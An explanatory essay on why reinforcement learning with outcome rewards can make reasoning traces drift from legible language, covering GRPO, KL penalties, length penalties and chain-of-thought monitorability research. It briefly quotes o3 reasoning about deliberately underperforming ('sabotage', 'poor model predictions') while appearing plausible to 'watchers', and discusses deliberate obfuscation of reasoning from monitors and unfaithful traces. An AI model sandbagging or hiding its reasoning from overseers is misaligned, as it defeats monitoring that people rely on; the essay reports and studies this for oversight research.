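# Why reasoning trained on outcome rewards moves away from readable language

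## How a reward for answers changes the reasoning before them

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. People can usually read this working, which is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer but not the trace, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. After long training of this kind, some models write traces that people struggle to follow, and researchers disagree about why.

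Safety teams read reasoning traces, or have other models read them, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this practice in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They list several things that could undermine it, including drift away from legible text as developers scale up reinforcement learning.

Published transcripts show four kinds of drift: language mixing, clipped shorthand, words with shifted meanings, and gibberish. Language mixing is a switch between human languages within one trace. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model with strong Chinese and English. Partway through an English geometry solution, the model writes "the ratio of相似 triangles", where the Chinese means "similar". Clipped shorthand drops small grammatical words. OpenAI's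 model o3, while weighing whether to do badly on a task on purpose, wrote "sabotage in more direct way: Provide poor model predictions maybe constant predictions". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces that passage, and the next lines contain a word with a shifted meaning. In the phrase "appear plausible to watchers", "watchers" means people who might be checking on the model. The same essay includes a gibberish transcript that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and keeps repeating itself.

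These kinds are not sharply separated. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the o3 transcripts from the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, "watchers" kept a fairly stable meaning while "illusions" and "overshadow" shifted between meanings. Similar vocabulary appears in samples that OpenAI published from another, experimental model, which include the phrase "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

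### From imitating text to passing a check

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a probability, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. The same idea can take more tokens in one language than in another. Li and colleagues point out that "undefined", in the mathematical sense, is a single token in English, while either of its usual Chinese equivalents takes two.

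Training adjusts the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of web text in many languages. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate responses that people have selected for quality. Nearly all of these responses use a single language, because people have to read them. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Korbak and colleagues observe that, up to this point, almost all the pressure on the model comes from text that people wrote or judged.

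In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a pass or a fail. This is an outcome reward, meaning that the score depends only on the final answer. The model starts RLVR with what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a strong tendency from pretraining to use words roughly as people use them. But they doubt whether outcome rewards still give the model any incentive to keep its reasoning legible.

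A reward for the answer changes the trace all the same, and the mathematics of the update makes this plain. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, split a response to a question $x$ into a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$. For one sampled response, the standard update pushes the model's parameters in the direction

$$(r-v)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\;+\;(r-v)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)$$

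where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $r$ is the reward and $v$ is a baseline, the score the response has to beat. The first term moves the probability of the trace and the second moves the probability of the answer. The same number multiplies both. So a checker that reads only $a$ ends up training $c$ just as hard.

In practice, training often doesn't reward the answer alone. A developer may also penalize long traces or reward style. Korbak and colleagues also describe indirect pressure on the trace. The same weights often produce both the trace and the visible answer, so training the answer to please readers can change the trace too.

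### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used RLVR algorithm that came out of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Its particular trick is the baseline. Older methods trained a second model to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and compares them with each other. Once the program has scored them all, each response $i$ gets an advantage:

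$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how much better or worse the response did than its group, in units of the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens in the contexts where they occurred, and a negative one lowers it.

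Take four responses to an algebra problem, two right and two wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 too. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has −1. Now suppose that one of the correct responses has the word "marinade" sitting between two lines of sound algebra. "Marinade" gets +1. So does the line that solved the equation, because the algorithm has no step that separates the tokens that did the work from the ones that were merely there. (If the word is just as common in failed responses, the pushes up and down should roughly cancel over many groups, though training may turn some accidents into habits before they do.)

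*OR Else* (2026) notes that the size of the push depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes the +1 above to about +0.87. The mix of results matters more. If all four responses are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If only one is right, its tokens get about +1.73, since a group with little variation has a small standard deviation to divide by. A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets a larger push per token than a success on a problem of medium difficulty, regardless of what the response contains.

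### What the objective does about wording

GRPO as DeepSeek describes it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has two further parts, a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from an earlier model. DeepSeek's formula treats each response as a unit. The version below works token by token, which according to *PrAg-PO* (2026) is now the common choice in training software:

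$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}^{\,i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th response, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it gave when it produced the sample. Training aims to maximize $J$. The clip removes the incentive for large changes in one round. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a correct response by more than a fifth does not increase $J$ any further. But the limit is measured from the model that produced the samples, and that model is replaced after every round, so many small changes in the same direction can still add up to a large one.

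The last term looks further back. It compares the trained model with a reference model, a fixed earlier version, usually the one from which reinforcement learning began. This is the KL anchor, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. DeepSeek estimates it as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

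The expression is zero when the two models give a token the same probability. It is about 0.19 when the trained model gives the token twice the reference model's probability, and about 1.40 when it gives ten times that probability. The result is multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the best attainable model closer to the reference.

The KL penalty is especially important for readability because it is the only part of the objective that depends on how a trace is worded, whether or not the answer is right. But it is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out. Even when it is included, it rewards similarity to the reference model, so it favors readable traces only to the extent that the reference model writes readably.

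Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of one bit, while a split of 99 to 1 gives about 0.08. Entropy does not appear in the formula, but it affects how often an odd word can be reinforced, because an update can only reinforce text that the model has produced. Repeated rewards tend to concentrate probability on a few continuations, and the resulting loss of variety is called entropy collapse. After collapse, a model rarely tries alternatives to the text it favours, whether that text is plain prose or a strange phrase.

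### Legible is not the same as faithful

Legibility is how well a reader other than the model can follow a trace, so it depends on who is reading. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* uses weaker models as the readers because cheap monitors may end up doing much of the oversight.

The legibility of reasoning also depends on how the model was run. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, along with QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning and then gave coherent final responses. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. But *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on R1 through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No trace in the re-run scored above 5, while 29.4% of the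 original traces scored above 7. At least some of R1's most illegible reasoning may therefore be due more to how a company served the model than to how DeepSeek trained it.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a readable trace can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Korbak and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a model could actually reason through its tokens while giving them meanings nobody else can decode.

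How readable a passage of reasoning looks doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. A common test is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. By that test, a string of nonsense could prove essential or unnecessary.

### Two questions that sort the causes

Most of the proposed explanations differ on whether traces with the odd wording score better on average than plain ones would, and on whether the model uses the changed text to reach its answer.

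A developer who forbids odd wording in a model's reasoning should expect to lose some accuracy if that wording earns reward, and little or none if it doesn't. Directed compression is drift toward fewer tokens per idea because this raises the reward. Random drift has no effect on the reward and continues because nothing penalizes it.

The broadest list of possible causes is in 1a3orn's October 2025 essay, which gives six and presents them as speculation. The essay's chart sorts the causes by whether the strange text is "useful" and whether it is "thought", criteria similar but not identical to the two questions here. The table describes each cause in a sentence and classifies it.

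| Cause | Account | Does the reward favour it? | Does the model use the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New language | Words take on private senses that let the model think more compactly or effectively. | Yes | Yes |
| Spandrels | Useless tokens happen to accompany good reasoning and share its credit. | No | No |
| Context refresh | A stretch of filler breaks a repetitive line of thought and makes room for a fresh attempt. | Yes | As filler; the meaning is idle |
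| Deliberate obfuscation | The model disguises its reasoning from the people who may read it. | Only if training also acts on what the trace reveals | Yes |
| Natural drift | Wording wanders as the speech of an isolated island would, without getting better or worse. | No | Yes |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned routines that work well separately interfere and garble the output. | No | No |

Spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products that selection never favoured for their own sake, are hard to classify because training can reinforce a word that the reward doesn't favour. The reward is the same whether or not a response contains "marinade", but the update still gives the word +1 whenever it appears in a successful response. Much of the disagreement about gibberish is over how far what gets reinforced can differ from what the reward favours.

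1a3orn thinks deliberate obfuscation is unlikely, seeing no mechanism for it as long as developers do not train on the contents of the trace. Some evidence from o3 supports this view. If o3 used "marinade" to hide its thoughts, the word should be most common where a person might be checking on the model. But o3 used it 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does while solving routine science puzzles, and 6,943 times as often on puzzles about alignment, where it would have had a reason to hide them. This evidence is limited to one word from one model.

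Natural drift is probably not the full explanation, because it predicts no loss of accuracy when developers penalize non-human language, and 1a3orn's understanding is that there is some loss. Conflicting shards would show up mainly on unusual questions, such as those that combine two subjects rarely seen together, and should not grow much during training.

The six causes can overlap, and a habit can move from one row of the table to another. 1a3orn describes a possible history in which a strange token starts as a spandrel, is reinforced because it happens to refresh the context, and ends up as part of a working private language. In that case, the answers to both questions would depend on the stage of training.

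## The case that nothing holds the wording in place

Random drift requires only that many different traces earn the same reward and that nothing else in training favours one of them over another.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives two traces that meet the first condition. Both answer a question about a man who takes his dog to a groomer that charges 100 dollars and gives new customers 30 percent off. One small model, trained to imitate worked solutions, subtracts the discount and answers 70. Another, trained with RLVR, treats the 100 dollars as "the cost of the dog", which the question doesn't include, takes 30 percent off that, and also answers 70. A program that checks only the final answer gives both traces full marks.

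The general form of the argument starts from the expected reward. With $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the correct answer, it is

$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

Moving probability from one trace to another leaves this sum unchanged if both lead to the right answer equally often. There are usually a great many such traces. If each of ten steps in a solution has two equally good phrasings, the solution has 1,024 versions with the same score, before counting phrasings a person would find odd.

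### What a KL anchor fixes

The KL anchor can break these ties. Take a single question, let $r(z)$ be the average reward after trace $z$, and suppose that training sets the probabilities $\pi(z)$ so as to maximize

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)\;-\;\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the solution:

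$$\pi^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking the logarithm of the solution and rearranging gives $r(z)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference model cancel, and what remains is

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

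The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

For any two traces, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2)}\;e^{(r(z_1)-r(z_2))/\beta}$$

If the two traces earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the trained model keeps the reference model's proportions. If the reference model writes the plain version nineteen times for every odd one, so does the trained model, for any $\beta>0$, however small. At $\beta=0$ the penalty disappears, and every way of dividing probability among the top-scoring traces is equally good, so if these two are among them, a model that writes only the odd version also reaches the maximum.

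This changes when one trace earns even slightly more reward than the other. The table gives the factor by which the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-reward trace.

| β | Equal rewards | Edge of 0.001 | Edge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.11 | 2.72 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| 0 | undetermined | the better trace takes all | the better trace takes all |

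At $\beta=0.001$, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$. A clipped phrasing that the reference model used once for every 22,000 uses of the plain one would become just as common. So a weak anchor to the reference model can stop random drift at the optimum but barely resist compression, or any other change, that increases reward.

The figure of 22,000 is most secure when the edge is part of the reward itself, such as a small deduction for length. If the edge is instead one more correct answer in every hundred attempts, the calculation assumes that training changes the trace but not the step from trace to answer. If training also improves that step, the optimal model answers correctly after either trace. The relative odds of two traces that used to succeed 51% and 50% of the time then shift by only about 2%.

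### Why training may stop short of the optimum

All this describes where training would end if it ran to completion on exactly that objective, which GRPO does not quite optimize. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that DeepSeek's formula estimates the KL divergence correctly on average, but that GRPO uses it in a way that gives a biased gradient. That gradient resembles that of a KL divergence with the two models swapped.

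For a single choice between traces, the resting point of this biased version is $\pi(z)=\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/(\lambda-r(z))$, where $\lambda$ is again a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Traces with equal rewards still keep the reference model's proportions. But if the reference model writes two traces equally often, a reward advantage of 0.01 at $\beta=0.001$ now produces odds of about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. The contrast between random and directed change remains, although the exact size of the directed effect depends on how the software implements the penalty.

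A weak penalty also acts slowly. Suppose the trained model uses a word twice as often as the reference model. The penalty then pushes the word down with a strength of $\beta(1-\tfrac12)$, or 0.0005 at DeepSeek's setting, while the advantages that push it up or down are often around 1. Even if the word does not affect success, these advantages may not cancel closely over a few hundred occurrences, and a penalty two thousand times smaller will not offset what remains. The wording can therefore drift randomly even in a run with a penalty.

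Training can also be slow to remove text that does harm. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that overly long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. It attributes this partly to GRPO's original averaging, which gives every response the same total weight. Each token in a very long response therefore has little influence on the training update, so gibberish there isn't penalized effectively.

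### What published recipes do

*DAPO* drops the KL term altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning can move far from where it started, which makes the restriction unnecessary. The recipe reached 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, starting from a 32-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek's method had reached 47 from the same base with twice as many training steps. The result shows that a KL term is not needed for high accuracy, but it provides little evidence about readability because the AIME score depends only on final answers. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also uses DAPO's objective without a KL term by default.

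DeepSeek kept the penalty but made it weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for both R1-Zero and the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between set markers. It chose not to constrain what the reasoning contained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. For R1, DeepSeek also set the clip $\varepsilon$ to 10, while most developers use 0.2. A single round could then reward raising a response's probability up to elevenfold.

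DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so during the last 400 the penalty compared it with a version that had already been through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. An appendix explains that replacing the reference balances stability with room to explore over thousands of steps, during which the model can move far from its first reference. DAPO cites the same movement as the reason for having no penalty.

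Such resets weaken the anchor to the original model. By the formula for the optimum, each completed stretch of training multiplies the previous reference by $e^{r(z)/\beta}$, so $i$ stretches multiply the original by $e^{i\,r(z)/\beta}$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this is the same as a single anchor to the original model with coefficient $\beta/i$. If every stretch had reached its optimum, R1-Zero's 26 stretches would have lowered the effective coefficient from 0.001 to about 0.00004.

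Even then, traces with equal rewards would keep their original proportions. But 400 steps may well be too few to reach an optimum. If a word becomes more common by chance between resets, the next reference model will also use it more often, and the penalty will then discourage a return to the old frequency. Twenty-five such small changes could add up, even though the penalty applied throughout the run. Resets do behave differently in practice from what the optimum suggests. *Gradient Regularization* compared periodic resets with a penalty that weakened on the schedule $\beta/i$, in training on human preferences. The schedule did better than a fixed penalty but worse than the resets, even though the schedule and the resets have the same optimum at each stage.

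ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement-learning runs, resets its reference model for a different reason. Its companion paper, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as training continues, until the model almost stops changing. ProRL therefore replaces the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and restarts the optimizer, which clears its running averages of past updates. The same paper finds that a KL penalty prevents entropy collapse more reliably than DAPO's looser clip or a change in sampling temperature, and recommends keeping one. In these long runs, then, the penalty keeps the model close to a recent version of itself rather than to the original model.

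A developer can also keep wording from drifting without a KL penalty. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a frozen "junior" model can take over a trace at any word boundary from the "senior" model being trained, so the reward depends partly on whether the junior can use what the senior wrote. Of the tokens whose frequencies plain GRPO shifted furthest from the junior's, 91% moved back toward the junior's frequencies under this method. This result alone does not show that the shifted wording served no purpose, because the method would discourage any wording that confuses the junior, including useful private shorthand as well as accidental changes.

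### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller, of Saarland University, try to prove in general terms that RLVR allows language drift. They treat human language as a fixed probability distribution $P$ over traces and answers, and define a model's drift as its average distance from $P$ over questions:

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

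The paper defines an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a supervised fine-tuning run as any sequence whose fit to its training data never gets worse.

According to Theorem 1, an RLVR run can drift any distance from human language. For each question, the proof pairs the best answer with the trace that people are least likely to write. It then constructs models that assign more and more probability to that pair. The reward never drops below its starting value, while the distance from human language grows without bound.

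This proof does not involve sampling, gradients or step sizes, so a run in this sense may jump from ordinary English to an unreadable trace in one update. The theorem therefore shows that unlimited drift is compatible with rising reward, but not how likely it is. Sullivan and Koller accept this, and write that RLVR provides a setting for drift but does not itself cause it. Their runs also have no KL penalty.

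The measure of drift causes a more serious difficulty. It becomes large whenever a model rarely writes something that people do write, even if everything the model writes is perfectly clear. Suppose that people use two equally good phrasings half the time each, and a model uses one of them 99.9% of the time. Its drift is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}\approx 2.8\ \text{nats}$$

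A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. A second model that writes gibberish in half its responses and matches human proportions in the rest would have a drift of only $\ln 2$, about 0.7 nats. It would have to write gibberish in about 94% of its responses to match the drift of the repetitive but readable model.

The problem affects Theorem 1 directly. The proof would work equally well with the clearest human trace in place of the least likely one. As a model came to write that trace every time, the probability of every other human trace would approach zero and the measured drift would go to infinity. Entropy collapse, which DAPO reports in its first GRPO runs, would raise this measure even if every trace stayed in good English.

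Reversing the order of the two distributions, so that the model comes first, gives a ranking closer to a reader's. The repetitive model then scores about 0.7 nats, while the model that writes gibberish half the time scores about 6.2 if people write that gibberish once in a million responses. Most KL penalties put the trained model first, although, as noted above, GRPO's gradient behaves more like the other order.

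Theorem 2 gives a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. A model that gives almost no probability to text in its training data fits that data poorly, so the data keeps the model within some distance of human language. The limit can be very large, because it depends on how much the data differs from ordinary writing. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a particular RLVR run on the same task.

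Drift also has a finite limit under RLVR with a fixed KL anchor, at least at the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model, so drift can exceed the reference model's own by at most $1/\beta$ nats. This limit is 10 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1, but 1,000 nats when $\beta$ is 0.001, which is too loose to guarantee readable text.

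The strongest claim, Theorem 3, is that limiting drift limits reward. For any cap on drift, there is a higher cap that allows a higher expected reward. The proof relies on a perfect model giving wrong answers zero probability. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the perfect model is infinitely far from human language by this measure. Every model with finite drift therefore falls short of the maximum reward, and moving it a little toward the perfect model raises its reward. If it was already the best model under its cap, the move must also take it over the cap.

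This argument holds even if the traces do not change. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever they write beforehand. A model that writes the same traces but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 0.37 nats. As its accuracy approaches 100%, its drift approaches infinity, even though its reasoning reads the same. So Theorem 3 does not prove that readable reasoning lowers reward.

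Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection and reply that a change in the answers alone is still language drift. Their example is a task so hard that people mostly get it wrong, so human-like traces on it are mostly mistaken. If a model kept writing such traces but began to answer correctly, it would have to be reading them in a new way, and the words would no longer mean what they meant to the people who wrote them.

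The reply is somewhat persuasive for hard tasks, where a model that outperforms people cannot go on reasoning exactly as they usually do. But the model could still write correct arguments that a trained reader can follow, even if hardly anyone would have come up with them. Many good proofs are like this. The measure counts such arguments as drift because it records how often people write something, not how easily they can read it. The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that developers may be unable to make traces easier to monitor without harming performance at the frontier. The theorem gives no estimate of how much performance would be lost, and the paper has no experiment on this point. The main support it cites is that R1 lost a little accuracy when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language.

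### Why training may stay close to its starting point

When an objective leaves proportions undetermined, training does not necessarily choose them at random. It starts from a particular model and learns from that model's own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this keeps reinforcement learning near its starting point even without a KL penalty. If they are right, the strongest premise of the case for random drift is much weaker.

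In their explanation, training repeats two steps. First, the model samples responses, and the reward in effect keeps the successful ones. Then the model moves toward those. Suppose that out of a hundred responses, 60 are correct and plainly worded, 3 are correct and oddly worded, and 37 are wrong. Removing the wrong ones leaves 60 plain and 3 odd, so the model improves while the ratio of plain to odd wording stays at twenty to one.

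Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the fully successful model closest to the starting one in KL divergence. This is the reference model with its unsuccessful traces removed and the relative proportions of the rest unchanged. The anchored optimum approaches the same model as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero but stays positive. On this account, the sampling and update procedure determines what the reward leaves open.

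A test of the idea used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the KL coefficient at zero. The reward depended only on success or failure. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy caused substantial forgetting. A version that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. Two methods that learned from other sources' responses moved further from the original model. GRPO therefore seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own samples, not because it penalizes mistakes.

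A smaller experiment more closely resembles the problem of equally good wordings. The researchers trained a simple network to label images of handwritten digits as even or odd, and accepted any even digit as a label for an even image. Many ways of distributing the labels therefore earned full reward, just as many wordings do. The network trained with reinforcement learning again stayed closer to the original than one trained to imitate an arbitrary set of correct labels. It did not reach the closest possible solution, though, and a network trained to imitate that solution forgot even less.

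Large models do not exactly meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires each update to match the filtered samples as well as possible, and it assumes a geometry that the set of models a neural network can represent generally lacks. According to the paper, training may therefore miss the closest solution. In the simplest model of learning, with one adjustable score per trace, the average gradient even increases the more common of two equally successful wordings relative to the other. In the example above, the 60 plain responses would extend their lead over the 3 odd ones. This kind of error makes text more repetitive, but makes it stranger only if the common wording was already strange.

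Chance can still move the proportions, because each update uses a limited number of samples and no penalty pulls the model back afterwards. *RL's Razor* also tested far smaller runs than R1-Zero's, and it says that the behaviour of frontier-scale models is unknown. A model can also stay close to the reference model on average and still develop conspicuous oddities. A reader would notice a word that went from one token in a million to one in a thousand, but the change would add only about 0.006 nats per token to the KL divergence from the reference model.

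The closest successful model may also be far from the starting model. When the starting model already solves a problem fairly often, training can make its existing solutions more frequent, with little reason for the language to change. When it almost never succeeds, it has few successful traces to build on. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift occurs in this second case, as a side effect of learning new ways to reason, and they test this idea on three small models. R1-Zero falls between the two extremes. It solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems on a first attempt at the start of training and 77.9% by the end, so it began with some successful traces to make more common and many problems on which it usually failed.

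## The case that reward favours shorter reasoning

The argument for random drift assumes that different wordings earn the same reward. Once training penalises tokens, a short version of a reasoning step earns more than a long version of the same step, so updates favour the short one. Developers have a reason to add such a penalty, since long traces take time and computing power to produce.

A model can shorten a trace by packing each step into fewer tokens, skipping a step, or dropping a second check of the answer. A score for length doesn't distinguish between these, so a shorter trace is not by itself evidence of directed compression.

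### Where the pressure comes from

Reward favours shorter reasoning most directly when the developer adds a length penalty. Suppose that all four responses to a question are correct and earn a reward of 1, minus 0.0001 per token. Two responses use 300 tokens and two use 400, so their rewards are 0.97 and 0.96. The mean is 0.965 and the standard deviation is 0.005, which gives the shorter responses an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Right and wrong answers had the same advantages in the earlier algebra example. A penalty a hundred times smaller would also give +1 and −1, although training software often adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which shrinks the advantages when the rewards are very close together.

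The penalty matters much less when the group contains a mistake. If one of the 400-token responses is wrong, the two short correct responses get about +0.59, the long correct one +0.56 and the wrong one −1.73. Length therefore has the most influence on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. When every response is wrong, a plain per-token penalty favours the shortest one.

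A KL penalty as weak as DeepSeek's offers little protection here, because saving a hundred tokens adds 0.01 to the reward, the same amount that outweighed the penalty in the earlier calculation.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three length rules and shows that they differ in how long they keep favouring shorter responses. The rule from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI gives the shortest correct response in a group a bonus and the longest an equal deduction, however small the difference in length. Wrong responses can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. Because each response's length is judged against others in its group, the pressure to shorten continues no matter how short the responses become. A method called L1 instead puts a target length in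 the prompt and deducts reward for missing it in either direction, so it encourages shorter responses only when the target is lower than what the model would have written anyway.

ThinkPrune instead cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens and grades whatever the model has written by then. With a limit of 350 tokens, the two 400-token responses in the example would probably lose their answers and score zero, which would again produce advantages of +1 and −1. With a limit of 450, all four would fit and score 1, so the update would be zero and there would be no pressure to shorten them. Any training run needs some maximum length, though, so a mild version of this pressure can exist even when the developer isn't trying to shorten traces.

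GRPO can also favour certain lengths without any rule about length, because DeepSeek's original formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones. If two correct responses both have an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 1/300 in a 300-token response and 1/400 in a 400-token one, so the push per token is a third stronger in the shorter response. The same division weakens the push against long wrong responses, as DAPO found with gibberish.

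In practice the second effect seems to have been larger. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and made wrong answers on test problems much shorter. *RL in Name Only* (2025) similarly reports that an iterative fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than when trained on right ones alone.

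GRPO's division by length is therefore a poor explanation for compressed traces. It is also absent from the token-by-token formula given earlier, which divides by the total length of the group. Explicit length penalties are a much better explanation, though a small penalty has only a small effect under Dr. GRPO's other change, which removes the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the worked example are then only +0.005 and −0.005, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

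### What DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand saves

DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, looks like a clear example of directed compression. DeepSeek trained it with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. In a 2026 post, 1a3orn gave it puzzles in which it had to order several events with animal names under a list of constraints. Software can generate endless puzzles of this kind, so any particular one is very unlikely to have appeared in the model's training.

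The traces became terser as they went on. Early passages were mostly grammatical sentences, with a few missing verbs. Later ones dropped many more verbs, ran words and punctuation together without spaces, and replaced the animal names with abbreviations. By crude counts, forms of "to be" became rarer through the trace, and punctuation without a following space became more common. The model also occasionally used a Chinese word in its English reasoning, despite the reward for consistency.

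But the abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each in DeepSeek's vocabulary, while the model's short forms "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Bird" are one token each, and so are "Ct" and "Bd". 1a3orn then took a later passage of 92 tokens and wrote the shortened words out in full, which reduced it to 89. If the abbreviations had developed in training to save tokens, writing them out should not make the passage shorter. From this and from hundreds of traces by other open models, 1a3orn concludes that the models are imitating the hurried notes people write for themselves, a style they learned from human text.

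The counts rule out a code carefully fitted to the tokenizer. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a length penalty encouraged the shorthand, because the rewritten passage restores the full words but not the missing verbs, and leaving out "is" usually saves a token. The abbreviations and dropped verbs belong to the same style, so that style could still be shorter overall than ordinary prose.

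Reinforcement learning also does not search for the shortest code. Human notes already contain a style with missing verbs, missing spaces and short names, and a model that adopts this style because it uses fewer tokens overall may also adopt the parts that use more. At 0.0001 per token, the three extra tokens from abbreviations in that passage reduce the reward by 0.0003. A response that saved a hundred tokens elsewhere would gain 0.01, more than thirty times as much, and its "Dg" would share the positive advantage. So the shorthand may have come from human text, and the penalty may have made it more frequent.

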